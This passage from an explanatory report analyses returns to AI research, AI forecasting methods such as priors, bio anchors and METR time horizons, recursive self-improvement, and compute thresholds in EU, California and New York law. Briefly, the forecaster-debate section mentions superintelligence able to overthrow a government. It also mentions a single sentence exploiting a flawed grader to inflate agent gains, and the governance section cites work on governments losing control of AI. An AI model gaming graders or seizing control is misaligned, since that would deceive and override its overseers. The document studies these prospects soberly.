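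Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4. But the growth was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network. Fitting a statistical model that allows for such jumps gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, for returns of only 0.83. Testing had a statistically significant effect on progress (p = 0.004). However, developers may have run more tests when they expected good results, in which case expected progress was partly driving the testing.

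Erdil and colleagues also studied four fields, including reinforcement learning and SAT solvers (programs that look for a solution to a set of logical conditions), where they had only one figure per field for the total improvement in efficiency. They started with deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and updated them using that figure and the growth in the number of authors, so the results depend partly on the starting assumptions.

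Tadepalli compares these with estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

| Field | Estimate by | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
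| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Leading AI companies | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Several kinds of software | Eth and Davidson | not given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates are also not independent, since several rely on the same data about progress in computer vision.

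Simple division may also overstate the returns. In all five fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, it gave a higher estimate than their statistical method, and the difference ranged from tiny for computer vision to threefold for chess. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 comes from simple division. If it is overstated by as much as the chess estimate was, the corrected figure would be less than 0.4.

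Forecasting models often need a single value despite this uncertainty. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, uses software returns of 1.25 and cites the chess and vision results. That is a reasonable middle value, but forecasters should also try 0.8 and 2, because the choice can determine whether forecast progress speeds up or slows down.

### Experiments and researchers

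AI researchers test most new ideas by training models, so they need computing power as well as time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model.

Cunningham and colleagues combine people and computers into one measure of research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. If a company spends its budget well, it will buy each input until another dollar would be equally useful on either. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort grows when the company has 1% more of that input.

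For example, Ho and Whitfill assume that compute accounts for two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, while staff account for the other third. Total effort then grows at

(0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

a year. This is the first row in the table of effort measures, where it lowers the returns from 1.07 to 0.8. Leaving experiments out therefore makes researchers look more productive than they are.

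How far researchers can make up for a lack of compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. At an elasticity of zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would have no compute to test their ideas. At high values, extra researchers can make up for running fewer experiments, perhaps by choosing them more carefully.

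If researchers and compute start out equally important and AI increases research labour tenfold while compute stays fixed, total research effort would rise 4.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. It would rise only 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and not at all at zero.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity using changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. When they treated all research compute as the input, they estimated 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, they estimated −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero.

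The two results differ so much because large experiments keep needing more compute. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so a company whose research compute grows 3.7-fold a year can run about a quarter fewer full-sized experiments each year than the year before. Much depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. Many past improvements brought much larger gains in large models than in small ones, which suggests that they often can't.

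Researchers might adapt if large experiments became scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept expanding their compute. If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

A randomised trial would provide better evidence. A company could give some teams extra researchers, others extra compute and others both, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and propose using AI workers instead of people or asking research managers how much each change would help.

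### When AI supplies the effort

So far, research effort has come from companies hiring people and buying chips, which the formula does not model. If AI systems do the research, efficiency gains can also increase research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers.

The simplest case is one where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, so A can replace I in the formula:

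growth rate of efficiency = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as efficiency improves. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than the machines improve at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that such a machine "unquestionably" would.

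Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Such an acceleration can be gradual. With returns of 1.07 and no duplicated effort (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by less than 5%. Starting from growth of 0.92 a year, ten doublings would take about six years, compared with seven and a half at a constant growth rate. With returns of 0.8, each doubling would reduce the growth rate by 16%.

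AI companies still employ many people, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition for the present. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

1. the returns to research;
2. the percentage increase in research effort from a small improvement in AI capability;
3. the improvement in capability from a 1% gain in efficiency.

They estimate the returns at 1, assuming that both efficiency and effort triple every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

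No one has measured the increase directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, while Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16), which is below the threshold.

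The 9% figure is probably too high. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a survey of technical workers by the evaluation organisation METR found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would correspond to about 4% per point. Even an accurate estimate of how much faster people work would overstate the effect on research, because research also depends on experiments.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 17%, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and effort still triples, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. If the returns are 0.8, the threshold rises to 19%. The calculation is only weak evidence that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining,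 and it does not rule out a change soon.

Acceleration could also be temporary if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two steps, each using half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by slightly less than half, and further progress depends on the other step. A similar pattern appeared in a METR experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed.

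### Two conditions for acceleration

A model that treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher may overestimate what AI can do. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from how much work each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI does more work per unit of compute but can't do a wider range of tasks, people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks can partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.61. On that assumption, if AI could do half of the tasks at unlimited speed, research output would rise to at most about six times what people could produce alone. If AI can do a wider range of tasks but no more work per unit of compute, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more work.

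The condition on efficiency is that its returns exceed 1, and Tadepalli's central estimate is the 1.07 from dividing efficiency growth by staff growth. The condition on capability takes several steps to estimate:

1. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year.
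2. About 46% of that growth comes from better software, and the rest from more training compute.
3. In METR's set of tasks, longer tasks become rarer in such a way that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The logarithmic rate of this decline is 1.31 times the growth rate of task length.
4. The share of work left to people therefore shrinks at 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year.

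Tadepalli calculates the returns by dividing this rate by 0.39 × 0.86. The 0.86 is staff growth, and the 0.39 (1 minus the elasticity of 0.61) reflects how strongly the remaining human work holds back the rest. This gives about 3.45, far above the required 1.

The third step is the least reliable, because only 15 of the tasks with measured human completion times took longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the 1.31 figure to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

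To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli recalculated both returns 200,000 times with randomly drawn values for the inputs. Efficiency met its condition in 56% of the draws, capability met its condition in 85%, and both did in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because the input ranges only represent the spread of published evidence and the model itself may be wrong.

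The more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent acceleration even if both conditions hold. It assumes that people always do some of the work, so it does not cover fully automated research. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at an existing task.

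Tadepalli's conclusions sound different from those of Cunningham and colleagues, though both rest on similar returns of about 1, because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues assess whether today's models already improve research enough to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if recent trends in automation continued.

The figures AI companies publish about their own research are not yet enough to answer either question. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of them. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

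Such figures can rise without any change in the pace of progress, because AI might contribute a large share of research effort while new ideas become harder to find. Even a clear speed-up would not prove that progress had become self-sustaining, because a company might have hired more people or bought more chips at the same time. Testing whether progress was self-sustaining would require companies to publish how fast their staff, experiment compute and AI use were growing, alongside a measure of capability.

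## Forecasting capability from research trends

Few forecasters have enough data to model AI research in that much detail. Most choose one of four simpler methods, each of which uses a count of research differently.

| Method | Reasoning | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading topics from papers | Techniques that researchers write about more will matter more | Titles or abstracts over many years | Popular topics need not lead to better systems |
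| Counting research as trials | Every unit of research has some chance of producing the target technology | Past and future research effort, and a starting probability | It ignores how capable current systems are |
| Modelling inputs | Compute and efficiency grow until they reach the level that a capability requires | A growth rate for each input, and a link from inputs to capability | Errors in growth rates compound |
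| Extrapolating capability | A steady trend in measured capability will continue | A consistent measure over several years | It gives no warning that the trend will change |

### Reading topics from papers

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, published in MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) searched paper abstracts for signs of the next dominant technique. The abstracts came from arXiv's artificial intelligence category and ran from 1993 to November 2018. Words linked to hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", became rarer, while "data" and "network" became more common. Neural networks overtook other machine learning methods in the early 2010s, and mentions of reinforcement learning rose in the last few years of that period.

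Hao suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end, because a different technique had dominated each decade. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, expected the 2020s to bring another change.

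That makes five changes in five opportunities. After s successes in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for another success, which here is 6/7, or 86%. Yet the leading AI systems of late 2026 are still neural networks. Hao set no precise deadline and the decade is not over, but deep learning has become more dominant since 2019.

The abstracts give little support for the pattern. They start in 1993, after most of the supposed changes. Hao describes steady competition between several methods in the 1990s and 2000s, which does not fit well with a decade of Bayesian networks followed by a decade of support vector machines. The number of changes also depends on how techniques are categorized. Knowledge-based systems are a kind of symbolic approach, and anyone who treated machine learning as a single technique would find no change since the early 2000s.

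Counting mentions also doesn't explain why techniques lose favour. Hao attributes the decline of knowledge-based systems to people having to write too many rules and to rising costs. Neural networks had not met a comparable practical obstacle by 2019, and their results kept improving as companies spent more on compute. The main change was the spread of the transformer, which replaced one kind of neural network with another.

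Topic forecasts do better on narrower questions. For the Science4Cast benchmark, Krenn and colleagues turned 143,000 arXiv papers into a network of 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree" and "image processing". Two concepts are linked if they appear together in a title or abstract. A program receives the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021, then ranks 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they are to be linked in 2021.

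Each program's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of concepts that gained a link above a randomly chosen pair that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. The best programs scored 93%, and over 99.5% when the task was to find pairs that would appear together in at least three papers. Programs that used hand-picked features of the network, such as how much two concepts' neighbours overlap, did better than programs that learned their own features.

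A score of 93% can still produce many false positives, because only about 1–3% of the pairs gain a link. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million pairs gain one, and the ratings of the pairs that do and don't follow normal distributions with the same spread. A list of the highest-rated pairs that included 100,000 of those that gain a link would also include about 180,000 that don't.

These results are good evidence that researchers choose topics in predictable ways, but they don't show which combinations will work, because a failed experiment creates a link just as a breakthrough does. Some of the most connected concepts are generic phrases such as "real world" and "large scale". Krenn and colleagues also compiled the list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so it includes techniques that a forecaster working five years earlier could not have listed because nobody had invented them yet.

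### Counting research as trials

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses the amount of research to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson treats each unit of research as a trial with the same unknown probability of producing AGI, where every trial so far has failed.

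The forecaster starts with a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p is before any trials. Its density is proportional to

p^(v−1) × (1 − p)^(w−1).

The numbers v and w act like successes and failures from before the first trial, so the first trial has a chance of v / (v + w), which Davidson writes as 1/N. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the density by this changes w to w + n, so after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

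v / (v + w + n) = 1 / (N + n/v).

Davidson mostly uses v = 1, which gives 1/(N + n). The chance that the next trial fails is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance that the one after it also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Most terms cancel when these fractions are multiplied, so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule, the case N = 2, would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of the field's start in 1956, which is far too high for such an ambitious project. Davidson chose N = 300 after considering how long other ambitious technologies took, how often inventions transform society and how quickly mathematicians settle notable conjectures. These comparisons are loose, and Davidson favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability.

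If a trial is one calendar year, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020, and 16 more would take place by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) ≈ 4.2%.

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand work on AI. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. If that total grows at a steady rate, the number of trials per year is constant:

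trials per year = ln(1 + growth rate) / ln 1.01

The forecast then takes three steps.

1. Davidson treats growth of 4.3% a year, the average for US research effort between 1930 and 2014, as normal for a research field. This is 4.2 trials a year. With N = 300, the calendar-year version gives a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years. A field with normal growth would complete about 1,265 trials in that time, so N for researcher-year trials is about 1,266.
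2. For AI, Davidson uses growth of 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers. This is 10.5 trials a year, which gives 671 failures by 2020 and 168 further trials by 2036.
3. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 168 / (1,266 + 671 + 168 − 1) ≈ 8%.

This forecast uses a publication count directly, but the choice of count matters less than one might expect because faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future trials. Growth of 8.8% a year, the rate for AI publications in OpenAlex, would give a forecast of 7%. Growth of 44% a year, the rate for machine learning papers on arXiv, would give 14%. With steady growth, the forecast cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, because only 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 were still to come.

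A change in the growth rate has a larger effect. If total researcher-years had grown by 11% a year until 2020 and by 44% a year afterwards, the chance would be 23%.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. One doubling of researcher-years counts for about as much as five doublings of compute, a ratio Davidson takes from the 44-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest run costs $100 million by that year, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson's central estimate is 15%, higher mainly because it gives half the weight to a late starting date, since AGI may have been impossible until training runs could use roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks.

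The lower spending assumption soon looked too cautious. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Epoch AI has since estimated 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed $100 million in two and a half years.

| Definition of a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
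| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

None of these versions uses evidence from current AI systems. Davidson compares the forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much research took place and that AGI doesn't exist yet. By the end of 2026, the calendar-year version has counted six more years without AGI and has only ten left, so its probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. The researcher-year version falls from 8% to 5%. Over the same six years, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that complete software tasks lasting many hours, which should make AGI by 2036 seem more likely. Davidson acknowledges that the method leaves out such evidence and offers the result as a starting point that forecasters can update.

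A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer, calls the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. Davidson sets N so that monthly trials give about the same answer as yearly ones, so the length of a trial is not a serious problem. The assumption of a constant probability is harder to defend, because a year of research in 1960 had little chance of producing AGI on the computers of the time. Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These gave much lower yearly chances at first, but within a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple version's.

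### Modelling compute and efficiency

Input models use effective compute instead of trials. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute AGI would require and how fast effective compute is growing. If the requirement is R times the current level and effective compute grows G-fold a year, it will reach the requirement in ln R / ln G years.

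Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" report estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with biology, such as the computation in a human brain, and its forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2023 Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective that uses a comparison by John Crox, argues that both dates now look too late. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to later data from Epoch AI.

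| Quantity | Growth per year: forecast | Growth per year: later estimate | Growth over five years: forecast | Growth over five years: later estimate | Error after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 3.7-fold | 243-fold | 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 605-fold | 140,000-fold | 230-fold |

About three quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra relied mainly on the ImageNet study but assumed slower progress, because gains on a narrow, well-defined task might not carry over to AGI. Cotra acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

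If AGI required 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 2032. Davidson's full model gave 2030 when Crox put in the newer growth rates.

The corrected date is also uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth for language models range from about twofold to tenfold or more a year. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as it did in Epoch AI's data, the date in this example is 2034 with twofold efficiency growth and 2028 with tenfold growth.

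The amount of compute that AGI requires is even harder to estimate. Davidson cites 10²⁴ operations for a human brain's first 30 years and 10⁴¹ for the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. Even if compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would take more than 16 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. The retrospective argues that the choice of comparison mattered little for Cotra's forecast because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out, but concedes that this may have been luck.

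Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as efficiency growth. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Even so, improving one input might not have improved the forecast. A forecaster in 2020 whose model produced a date of 2030 might have found that date implausible and adjusted other assumptions until the result looked reasonable.

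Newer input models also need an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, says its estimate for early 2025 was too high. It now thinks AI sped up research by roughly that much only by late 2025, and stresses that the true level is very uncertain.

### Extrapolating capability directly

A forecaster can also extend a trend in AI capabilities, without counting papers, researchers or compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides one such trend. METR gives each AI system more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the system's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

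Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses the same data to argue that growth since 2024 has been much faster, at about tenfold a year.

These rates give very different forecasts even over a short period. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon that METR had measured, about five hours. By the end of 2026, 13 months later, doubling every seven months would raise this to about 18 hours, and tenfold annual growth would raise it to about 61. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reports that software forecasts made only a month earlier seemed much too conservative.

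METR's tasks cannot show which figure is right. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best systems could do most of its tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results also depend more on the statistical method as systems approach the limit of the test. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less, so the estimated growth rate also fell.

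A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how well AI can do other work. METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. Its tasks also need little background knowledge, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in most jobs.

The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks depends less on any one set of tasks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

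score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, a new one can extend the scale after an old one becomes too easy.

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that rate continues, capability will rise from GPT-5's 2.65 to about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert that level into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, so 17 of them would be about 71 working weeks of 40 hours.

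The range is wide because each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. The 95% interval for the growth rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. After three years, forecasts based on the two ends of that interval differ by 0.66 units, or 11-fold in time horizon.

Ho and colleagues also found that, if used in September 2024, the method would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived. When they allowed the trend to change slope once, the best fit had the change in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

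### What research data add

A capability trend already includes the effects of papers, people, chips and data, so a forecaster who expects it to continue gains little by measuring research growth separately. Data on research growth are mainly useful for spotting signs that the trend may change.

Ho and colleagues use a formula that separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units of capability a year, while better algorithms and data add about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the observed growth of 0.55. If compute instead doubled every 20 months, as it might once budgets grow no faster than the economy, it would add only 0.07 units a year, and total growth would fall to 0.37. After three years, the time horizon would be about one-ninth of what the old trend implied. The slowdown would be larger if gains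 from algorithms depend on growing compute.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses the same kind of reasoning to predict that time horizons will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of compute spending. Suppose that share rises from 1% to 50% in two years while total compute grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning would then grow about 35-fold a year, but only fivefold a year after its share stopped rising. A forecaster with spending data could expect this slowdown before it appeared in any benchmark.

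Publication counts would not have given such a warning in 2024. Growth in computer science papers on arXiv barely accelerated after 2021, even though the growth rate of AI capability nearly doubled. In Pan's data, proposals for new reinforcement learning methods surged during 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared. Papers often follow a success, as they did after AlexNet. Spending and chip orders are better early signs because companies must commit to them before they train a model.

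Research data could also help to confirm an acceleration. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method for detecting accelerations usually caught a doubling in the growth rate of capability within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. If the prior chance of an acceleration is 10% and the method catches every real one, an alarm is correct only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23% of the time. An alarm would be more credible if experiment compute or the amount of research done by AI had risen sharply just beforehand.

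### Where forecasters disagreed in late 2026

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed several forecasters who knew these trends well but drew very different conclusions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center.

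| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Christiano | one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Patel | superintelligence by 2030 |
| Erdil | around 20% chance of the same outcome as Kokotajlo before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation |

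Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether better AI can greatly accelerate AI research without more chips or real-world data. Erdil describes a feedback loop that might produce ten years of progress in six months. That would happen only if returns to research stayed high enough through many rounds of improvement, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they would. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. In Kokotajlo's view, progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly.

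The forecast in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) relies on a different premise, that AI research is easy to score. Patel proposes measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. AI systems could then improve at research as they have at mathematics. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work is finding measures that AI cannot exploit and building the data and tasks behind them.

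Some evidence supports both Patel and Wu. The transformer was developed for translation but also worked for many other tasks, which supports Patel's view that gains on one measure often carry over to others. Patel also says that most improvements in training data came from better filtering and AI-generated text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. Wu's concern is consistent with the finding that a single sentence exploiting a flawed grader could reproduce the largest reported gains from rewriting AI agents' instructions.

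Patel also accepts that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but expects rapid progress in AI research to produce general ability later. A forecaster who doubts that it will can accept all the trends in papers, compute and benchmarks and still expect general ability to take a long time.

The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo has narrowed. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion, participants estimated when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Erdil's median for full automation is now about 14 years away, although that is not quite the same question. More years of steady growth would not do much to settle their remaining disagreement, because both positions are compatible with steady growth until AI can do most of the research. It would be much better evidence to see how a company progressed if its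 computing power stayed fixed while AI took over more of its research.

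## What research growth implies for governance

Several AI laws apply only to models whose training used more than a fixed number of operations. Compute is a convenient test because developers can calculate it before training starts, without anyone having to agree on how to measure capability. But as research lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The number of papers matters here only to the extent that the research in them makes training more efficient.

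### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

Suppose that a model with some dangerous capability takes C₀ = 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that efficiency rises by a factor of a each year. After t years the same capability takes

C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ.

It comes within reach of a smaller budget T after ln(C₀/T) / ln a years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
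|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 months |

The first two rates are common estimates for training, and the third is MIRI's estimate for catching up with an existing capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose control of AI development, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

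The amount of compute a training run uses affects how hard the run is to find. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days, while 100 chips could finish a run of 10²³ operations in about a month.

Anthropic has provided direct evidence that the problem already exists. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning. However, a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceed 10²⁶.

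A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so if budgets keep rising, more models will cross any given threshold. Lawmakers who want to cover only the few most advanced models may have to raise it. But covering every model with a certain dangerous capability requires lowering it as efficiency improves, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

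### Why small developers may gain less

The calculation above applies one rate of progress at every scale, but many of the largest gains in efficiency have depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) has become 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. After three years at these rates, a small developer could do 3.4 times as much pretraining with the same compute, and a frontier company almost 16 times as much.

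Scale dependence should also make a compute threshold lose its effectiveness more slowly. As a capability needs less compute, its training run moves to a smaller scale, where the next improvement saves proportionally less. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual efficiency gain is tenfold at 10²⁶ operations and shrinks steadily, on a logarithmic scale, to twofold at 10²². A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 3 × 10²³ after three years. That is three times as much as with a constant tenfold gain, but still less than 1/300 of what it takes today.

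Small developers can also catch up with little training compute by training on a stronger model's outputs or adapting an open model. Scale dependence is therefore a reason to doubt that small developers will train powerful models from scratch, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will have such models.

### The thresholds in current law

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute, but they differ in how easily they can change the number.

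| Law | Threshold | Additional test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | the European Commission can also designate models below it | the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | the strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | the state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million in annual revenue | the state legislature |

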